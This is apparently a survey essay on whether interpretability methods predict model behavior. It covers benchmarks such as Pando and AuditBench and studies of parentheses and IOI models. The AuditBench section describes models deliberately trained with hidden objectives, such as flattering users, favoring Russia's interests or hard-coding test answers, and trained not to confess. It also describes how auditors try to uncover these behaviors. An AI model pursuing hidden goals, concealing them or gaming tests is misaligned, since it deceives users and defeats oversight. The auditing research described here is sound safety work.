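Zhong and colleagues explain the gap between methods with an analysis of variance. For 80 car models and the five fields with two values, they turned each method's output into a score per field. They calculated how much of the variation in these scores came from which field was scored, what value it had, and whether the model's rule used it.

| Method | Which field (%) | Its value (%) | Whether the rule uses it (%) |
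|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4 | 1.9 | 55.5 |
| Ordinary gradients | 5.3 | 2.0 | 19.0 |
| Logit lens | 46.8 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| SAE, most active features | 10.2 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| SAE, most distinctive features | 32.9 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

RelP gives color an average score of 10.0 in models whose rule uses color and 1.8 in the others. By contrast, the descriptions in the list of distinctive SAE features mention the car's condition about 123 times when the rule uses condition and 110 times when it doesn't, and they never mention color. An agent reading that list learns only what it already knew, that the prompt is about a car in some condition. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track how the model uses a field, while the other methods mostly track whether the field is present.

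This plausibly explains the agent's results, but it doesn't settle what SAEs contain. The SAE scores count how often the features' automatic descriptions name a field, and descriptions in the gradient-ranked list almost never do. For a car model that answers yes for used cars, that list includes features described as "code structure and related programming concepts" and "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". One of these features might respond to the rule even though its description doesn't mention it. The SAEs were also trained on Gemma-2 before the fine-tuning, so they wouldn't have learned a feature for the new rule. A fairer test of SAEs would ignore the descriptions and compare the features' activity between models that use a field and models that don't.

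The task also suits gradients because each field has its own words in the prompt, and adding up the scores for those words gives a score for the field. This would be harder if a decision depended on something like the tone of a whole message.

Gradients also estimate how the output would change if the input changed. An auditor who could choose the inputs would get similar information by changing one field at a time and rerunning the model, which takes ten extra runs per car. *Pando* doesn't allow this, so part of RelP's advantage may depend on the restriction.

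### A known rule in unknown weights

The fine-tuning changed only the parts of the attention heads that control where they attend and what they copy. That limits where the new computation can begin, but nobody has worked out which heads perform which test.

*Pando* therefore measures whether a method is useful for prediction, not whether it has found the right circuit. RelP can score well by identifying the right fields without giving the agent any information about the heads involved. Circuit tracing could find the correct circuit and still score badly, because GPT-5.1 has to interpret a huge graph, which Zhong and colleagues cut to about 200,000 tokens to fit in the prompt. Circuit tracing's low score is fairly good evidence that the circuits don't help in this form, but only weak evidence that they are wrong.

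### How much depends on the agent

In another published example, the rule uses color, horsepower and drivetrain. RelP gives these three fields the highest average scores, but the GPT-5.1 agent writes a rule that uses only color and drivetrain. That rule predicts 75% of the held-out decisions.

The agent's answers also vary from run to run. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) ran the RelP agent five times on one depth-3 model. The agent wrote a different rule almost every time, none of them fully correct, and its accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. On a depth-1 model, it was right every time. Variation this large makes a result on any one model nearly meaningless, but it should shift an average over 240 models by only about 1 point.

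To test whether poor use of the tools explained the negative results, Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, spend about 25 hours improving the prediction agent. After 78 attempts, the best version scored 82.7% on car models without explanations, compared with 80.7% for RelP, and its gains in other settings were smaller. Adding SAE features, attention weights or hidden states made predictions worse. This suggests that a slightly better prompt would not make those methods helpful, although a different way of summarizing their output might.

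### How much depends on the training

All 720 models are versions of one small language model, and all learned a narrow task. Zhong and colleagues argue that methods that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to succeed in a real audit. This argument, like the similar one for InterpBench, holds only if the cause of the failure also exists in ordinary models.

One reason for doubt is that the fine-tuning reduced the models' general chat quality. Wang, Bau and Wallace tested 80 of the car models without explanations and found that it had fallen to about 86% of the original model's. When they taught models the same rules with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, chat quality stayed at about 94%.

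They reran nine of *Pando*'s methods on both sets of models. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general knowledge and chat quality had recovered most. Their four measures of how closely a model resembles the original together explained 25% of the variation in the logit lens's improvement, beyond the effect of depth. Some of the logit lens's failure in *Pando* may therefore come from damage done by the fine-tuning. The evidence is only a correlation, though, and doesn't show that the logit lens would beat the ten examples alone on an undamaged model. Zhong and colleagues had also tried mixing general text into the fine-tuning data. Both gradient methods still beat the examples alone, and the other internal methods still performed about the same as the examples alone.

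Training also affects how easy it is to interpret behaviors other than decision rules. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 small language models to have harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four tools that examine a model's internals still revealed the quirks much more easily under some training methods than others. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were generally much harder to interpret. A result from a single training method, like *Pando*'s, may therefore not hold when the same behavior is trained another way.

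### Searching for hidden objectives

Other tests with planted behavior resemble a real audit more closely. In 2025 Marks and others trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked teams of people to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). A team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer, so *AuditBench* uses a language model as the investigator.

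The benchmark has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters), each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests. The researchers planted each behavior using either example conversations or invented documents about the model, then trained the models in one of two ways not to confess. The investigator can chat with the model and use one extra tool. The investigator then submits ten guesses and succeeds if any is right.

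With chat alone, it succeeds 35.5% of the time. The best tool raises this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. This tool uses a second language model to write many varied openings, which the target model continues as plain text. SAEs and the logit lens help little on any type of model.

Whether internal tools help again depends on the training. On models that learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools average 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools average 3.5 to 3.8 points below chat alone.

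*AuditBench* is more realistic than *Pando* because its investigator can ask whatever it likes, as a real auditor would. But this makes it hard to tell whether a tool gave the investigator new information or just led it to ask a better question. In one group of models that are skeptical of AI regulation, SAE features about AI governance led the investigator to ask about policy, and its success rate rose from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. A tool that only varied the prompts reached 15 in 16. *Pando* removes this ambiguity by fixing the inputs. It also requires more precision, since a rule has to predict individual decisions and not just describe the behavior.

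Both benchmarks show that an agent can fail to use good evidence. One *AuditBench* model cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. SAEs revealed a feature about the format of competitive programming problems, but investigators kept asking general coding questions and missed the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. None of their internal tools is a gradient method, so *AuditBench* provides no evidence on the methods that did best in *Pando*.

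### Behavior that nobody planted

The poor results for SAEs seem to extend to natural behavior. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd responses that language models gave to ordinary prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma-3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30.

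An agent had to predict whether such an edit would change the behavior. It saw the conversation and could use one of three tools that describe a model's activations, including an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions on either model tested, and the result was the same with agents from three companies.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same kinds of tool have done better on planted behavior. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves a trace of the planted topic in the activations even when the prompt is unrelated, so an unexpected concept there is a strong clue. But the cause of a natural behavior is usually something in the prompt. The tools' outputs generally included both the cause and the behavior but almost never connected them. One tool's plain-language descriptions of activations gave the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

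*Pando*'s rules also depend on things in the prompt, which may be why SAEs do no better there than on natural behavior. Karvonen and colleagues did not test gradients. They excluded any tool that changes the prompt or the activations, because it could partly run the experiment whose result the agent has to predict. Gradients are a borderline case, since they estimate the effect of a small change without making it. They were the only internal methods that helped in *Pando*, and testing them on these edits would show whether they also work on behavior that nobody planted.

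## Predicting a trained model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs

*Pando* tests predictions on new cars generated in the same way as the ten examples. A wrong explanation can pass this test, because different rules often give the same output for every ordinary input. The philosopher Saul Kripke's example is "quus", an invented operation that gives the same result as addition if both numbers are below 57, and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers are correct under both rules.

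*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) applies this example to language models. In its addition experiment, every model gets nearly all sums right within the training distribution, but accuracy collapses outside it. The paper also argues that simple tests on unfamiliar inputs can't establish that a model follows a rule, because they only add cases to a finite list. That is true, but one well-chosen case can rule out a candidate rule. For example, the sum 60 + 60 distinguishes plus from quus, because the two give different answers there but the same answers on sums of small enough numbers.

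The same is true of explanations, such as the "doctor" and "male" readings of the neuron in Lee and colleagues' example. If two models give identical answers on familiar inputs, those answers can't show how the models will differ on unfamiliar inputs, but the models' internals might.

### Two rules for parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers, to label strings of parentheses true or false. Two rules fit the training data. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening parentheses as closing ones. The nested rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing parentheses never outnumber the opening ones. Under both rules, "(())" is true and "()))" is false. The rules disagree only on strings with equal numbers in the wrong order, such as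 "())(", and the training data contain none of these.

All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the familiar kind, but they differed widely on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree. Sixty-six models labeled all of these strings true, as the equal-count rule requires. Only three labeled them all false, as the nested rule requires, while 28 labeled at least 90% of them false and many fell in between.

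Li and colleagues then looked for attention heads that track the nesting. They call a position a violation if more parentheses have closed than opened by that point, so "()))" has violations at its third and fourth positions. They count a head as hierarchical if its attention at the end of the string, where the model gives its answer, cleanly separates violations from all other positions. It must do this on at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both kinds of position. They predict that a model with at least one hierarchical head will follow the nested rule on unfamiliar strings.

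Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labeled most of the unfamiliar strings false. Only 68% of the models that labeled most of the strings false had a hierarchical head, so the forecast missed about a third of them. One-layer models never have hierarchical heads and never learn the nested rule.

### Heads compared with training settings

The training settings also affect which rule a model learns. For example, all 30 two-layer models with the strongest weight decay (a penalty on large weights) favored the nested rule. Li and colleagues therefore compared three predictors on models that weren't used to fit the predictors. They measured each predictor's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a model that follows the nested rule above one that doesn't.

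| Predictor | AUROC, random split of all models | AUROC, unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

On a random split, the training settings predicted a model's rule better than its internals did. The second test reverses this result, but the settings could hardly have done well there. The models in each test group share one depth and one weight decay, so the only setting that varies is width, which has no significant effect on the rule. The 0.73 still means that the heads can partly distinguish models that differ in little more than their random seeds, which the settings can't do.

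The five statistics in the middle row predict the rule as well as the hierarchical heads do, even though none of them refers to nesting. They include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string. The forecasts are therefore good evidence that attention patterns carry information about the rule, but weak evidence that tracking violations is what matters.

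Li and colleagues repeated the test with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. "My dog who doesn't sing does dance" should become "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", but a model that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front produces "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The correct rule and this one give the same result on every training sentence. This time the sign was an attention head in the first three layers that attends strongly to the main clause's auxiliary.

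Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% favored the correct rule on unfamiliar sentences. This is only somewhat higher than the rate for all 79 models, which the published precision and recall imply was about 67%. The same calculation gives about 40% for the 20 models without the head.

### A pattern that works against the rule

An attention head could predict the nested rule because it helps carry out the rule, or only because the two tend to develop together. To test which, Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier positions, which removes any attention pattern but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

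The result depended on the type of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. On "())(", a violation-detecting head attends mostly to the third position and a sign-matching head to the other three. Removing the attention patterns made models with violation-detecting heads follow the nested rule less often, as expected. But models with sign-matching heads followed it more often, so their attention pattern was interfering with the nested rule even though it was a sign of it. Ablating one head at a time, or using average attention patterns instead of equal ones, gave the same result.

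This finding holds only when Li and colleagues classify heads by what they do on the unfamiliar strings, whereas the forecasts depend on classifying them by what they do on familiar ones. Under the familiar-string classification, ablating either type of head tended to reduce nested-rule behavior. The two classifications differ partly because a quarter of the heads that are sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favor violations on unfamiliar ones. The suppressing heads do predict the rule, but identifying them requires running the model on the same strings whose labels one wants to forecast.

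In the question task, ablating the heads changed behavior on unfamiliar sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so the sign seems neither to help nor to hinder there. Li and colleagues therefore describe the suppression as "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

The ablations also show that causal tests on familiar inputs can be poor predictors of the results on unfamiliar ones. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the two effects correlated at only 0.24. A researcher who ablated these heads only on familiar strings might have concluded that they hardly matter.

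### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion about causal evidence in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and predicted whether each of its answers would be correct. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model's activations hold the algorithm's variables.

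Huang and colleagues' main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed the algorithm's key variable on the new prompt. For IOI, the variable is whether the answer is the first or the second name. In the apple sentence ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to"), it should be "first". In another sentence that the model answers correctly, Anna and Paul are at school and Anna gives away a book, so the answer is "Paul", the second name. If the activations that hold the variable properly encode "first" in the apple sentence, copying their values into the school sentence should switch the output to "Anna". Huang and colleagues repeat this with several sentences, and the more often the output switches as predicted, the more likely they take the model's answer to the new prompt to be correct.

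Value probing takes less compute. It trains a linear classifier to predict the variable from the same activations and uses the classifier's confidence as the score. If the classifier can't clearly tell "first" from "second", the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

The five tasks are IOI, judging whether a price lies between two limits, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions from the MMLU exam collection, and following an instruction not to reveal knowledge of Harry Potter. Each task has two unfamiliar versions, which change details that shouldn't affect the answer. For example, the names in IOI become those of Chinese poets, prices get a different currency sign, and the options A to D become Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta.

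One kind of baseline used the probability the model gave to its own output as a measure of confidence. The other trained a probe to separate right answers from wrong ones using activations not chosen for their causal role, such as those at the prompt's last token. On the unfamiliar versions, counterfactual simulation did best in eight of ten cases and improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing generally did worse than the other methods that use causal features.

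The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence scores grows with the size of the shift. In one series of tests, the model has to name a city's country, and the prompt begins with two example cities from a single country. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy barely falls, and the best confidence score and counterfactual simulation both have an AUROC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy falls from 90% to 72%. The AUROC of the best confidence score drops to 0.74, while that of counterfactual simulation stays at 0.93.

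#### The same probe in two places

Besides using causal features, counterfactual simulation differs from the baselines in needing a known algorithm and several extra runs of the model. The same study makes a cleaner comparison by training the same kind of correctness probe at the last token and at the location of the causal variable. The table shows AUROC on the unfamiliar versions of three tasks. The second column gives the best of four confidence scores.

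| Unfamiliar version | Confidence | Probe, last token | Probe, causal variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency sign | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Prices, typing errors | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| IOI, Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| IOI, rephrased | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| City's country, other language | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| City's country, unusual examples | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 |

On unfamiliar prompts, a probe at the causal variable scores higher than a probe at the last token in every task where the two locations differ, by 0.11 on average. In the other two tasks, the causal variable is at the last token, so the two probes score almost the same. On familiar prompts, the probe's location affected the score only for IOI. With prices, for example, both probes scored 0.955 on familiar prompts, but their scores differed when the prompts used a new currency sign.

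This is good evidence that using the causal location helps, but not that causal features always predict best. On the rephrased IOI prompts, a probe on "background" activations, chosen because they don't hold the variable, scored 0.75, while the causal probe scored 0.67. Huang and colleagues also found early-layer features that had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted correctness poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly.

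Counterfactual simulation scores also need a check on where the variable's expected value comes from. For IOI, Huang and colleagues allow it to come from either the model's answer or the prompt. Anyone who works it out from the prompt already knows the right name and could compare it with the model's answer, so only a value taken from the model's answer allows a real prediction of correctness.

### Whether the two studies conflict

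Li and colleagues' result is compatible with Huang and colleagues', because a pattern that doesn't help cause a behavior can still predict it, even if causal features usually predict better. Li and colleagues nonetheless contrast the two results, saying that some causal experiments can mislead about which structures have predictive power.

Much of the contrast probably comes from what each study predicts. Li and colleagues compare many models produced by nearly the same training process. Among such models, a by-product of learning the nested rule can reliably indicate that a model has learned it. Their analogy is red hair, which helps predict painkiller tolerance even though dyeing someone's hair would not change that tolerance. Huang and colleagues compare one model's behavior across many inputs. A new currency sign can change a by-product without changing the answer, or the reverse, so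 the by-product may stop predicting the answer. A feature that the model uses to produce the answer is less likely to vary independently of it.

The methods also rely on different information. The hierarchical-head forecast needs only familiar strings, so people could use it to anticipate a model's failures before running the model on unfamiliar ones. Huang and colleagues' methods use the model's activations on the unfamiliar prompt itself, so they are closer to error detection than to forecasting.

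The task also matters, though less. Counterfactual simulation had its most striking result on IOI, where the algorithm is well understood. It reached 0.997 with Chinese names, against 0.77 for the best confidence score. Its lead was only 0.81 to 0.77 on MMLU questions with a distracting option added, where the known algorithm covers just the multiple-choice format.

The baselines also leave open whether part of the causal features' advantage comes from choosing them with the task in mind. Huang and colleagues used knowledge of the task to choose their causal features, while their non-causal features are either at a standard position or whatever remains after removing the variable. Hierarchical heads are chosen for their meaning without regard to their causal role, and nobody has added features of that kind to the comparison.

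Many of Li and colleagues' models label some unfamiliar strings by one rule and some by the other. To test the explanation based on targets, researchers could try to predict these models' labels string by string, using sign-matching heads and violation-detecting heads separately. If sign-matching heads predicted which models favor the nested rule but not which strings a given model gets right, the two studies' findings would be consistent.

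### What a prediction score measures

Prediction has a practical advantage over most scores used on ordinary models because it requires no known circuit, choice of ablation or agreement about what counts as a mechanism. Anyone can check a prediction by running the model. Barez and colleagues define an explanation's utility as people's accuracy in predicting held-out behavior with the explanation, minus their accuracy without it. They score causal validity separately. This separation matters for the parentheses models, where the five attention statistics would score well on utility but explain almost nothing about how a model labels a string.

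A correct account of one component can also lead to a wrong prediction. Eighteen of the one-layer models label an unfamiliar string true if it starts with "(" and false if it starts with ")". They can't be using this rule on familiar strings, because it would mislabel half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the finished model suppresses it on familiar inputs. If so, someone could describe exactly how such a model handles every familiar string and still fail to predict its output on "())(".

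A failed prediction is hard to interpret because the account of the model's mechanism could be wrong, or it could be right about one part of the model that another part overrides. A successful prediction is easier to interpret if it was specific and few other accounts would have led to it.

A simpler way to find out which rule a parentheses model follows is to give it "())(" and read the answer. Examining the model's internals is worthwhile only when the inputs that would distinguish the rules are unavailable, dangerous or expensive to test, or when nobody has thought of them. Li and colleagues' study doesn't cover that last case, because they already knew both rules when they defined a hierarchical head.

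### Conditions for a fair test

First, researchers need to fix the prediction before they run the test. The definition of a hierarchical head, for example, uses a threshold of 80%, and freedom to adjust such numbers afterwards can turn noise into a result, though in the question task the result held across a wide range of thresholds. Before extending a comparison from 40 neurons to 400, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) wrote down three possible outcomes and ruled out dropping neurons or changing the scoring afterwards.

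The explanation also has to beat a black-box method given the same data and similar compute. Otherwise it may get credit for something the model's outputs would have revealed anyway, as with the elicitation confounder in *Pando*. For counterfactual simulation, a matched baseline would use the extra runs to test paraphrases of the prompt and measure how often the answer stays the same. For Li and colleagues' forecasts, the training settings are a demanding baseline, which the heads failed to beat on the random split.

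Finally, rival explanations must predict different outputs on the test inputs. The parentheses strings meet this condition. Huang and colleagues instead chose changes that noticeably lowered the model's accuracy. This is useful for testing error detection, but it doesn't test rival explanations of the mechanism against each other.

### Attempts on larger models

Several projects from 2026 meet some of these conditions. In *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026) ranked 48 image classifiers by predicted accuracy on an unfamiliar style of picture, such as sketches for a model trained on other styles. For each classifier, they extracted a circuit for every class of object in different styles. They then scored the classifier by the average similarity between circuits for the same class, minus the average similarity between circuits for different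 classes. On one benchmark, this score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with actual accuracy, compared with 0.58 for the best of three standard measures that compare activations.

The correlation is strong, but the score predicts a model's accuracy, not which rule it follows. There is one classifier for each of the 48 combinations of four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularization. Training settings predicted the parentheses rules well, so the baseline to beat is a predictor that uses only those three choices.

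*From Data to Behavior* (2026) forecasts the effects of fine-tuning before it happens, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one case, its method predicted that a hidden behavior would appear 23.2% of the time, and the rate after fine-tuning was 63.4%. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change but badly underestimated its size. Methods that searched the training data for keywords or related meanings predicted 0% in every case, so they are too weak a baseline to show how much the model's internals contribute to the forecast.

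The closest match to a fair test is the competition described in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) by Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues. Each submission receives an olympiad-level mathematics problem, a model that solved it and a type of alteration, and must predict whether the model will fail on most of the altered versions. The organizers write each problem as a template, so a problem that asks for a length in a triangle, for example, can be generated again with other side lengths. The 30 test problems are private, which effectively forces teams to commit to a method in advance.

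The organizers tried two baselines on a model with 8 billion parameters. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time, and a classifier based on signs of uncertainty during the model's reasoning was right 69%. Both figures varied by 7 to 10 points across subsets of the data, so the difference between them is uncertain. The organizers scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026.

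Even a high score in this competition wouldn't necessarily support an explanation. Teams may use black-box statistics as well as activations, and they only have to predict whether a model will fail, not why. The organizers also leave out cases where a model doesn't clearly succeed or fail, which makes the task easier than a real audit. The templates would allow a more demanding version because they break each solution into steps. A team could name the step where it expects the model to rely on a shortcut, and the organizers could generate one set of problems where that shortcut gives the right answer and another where it doesn't.
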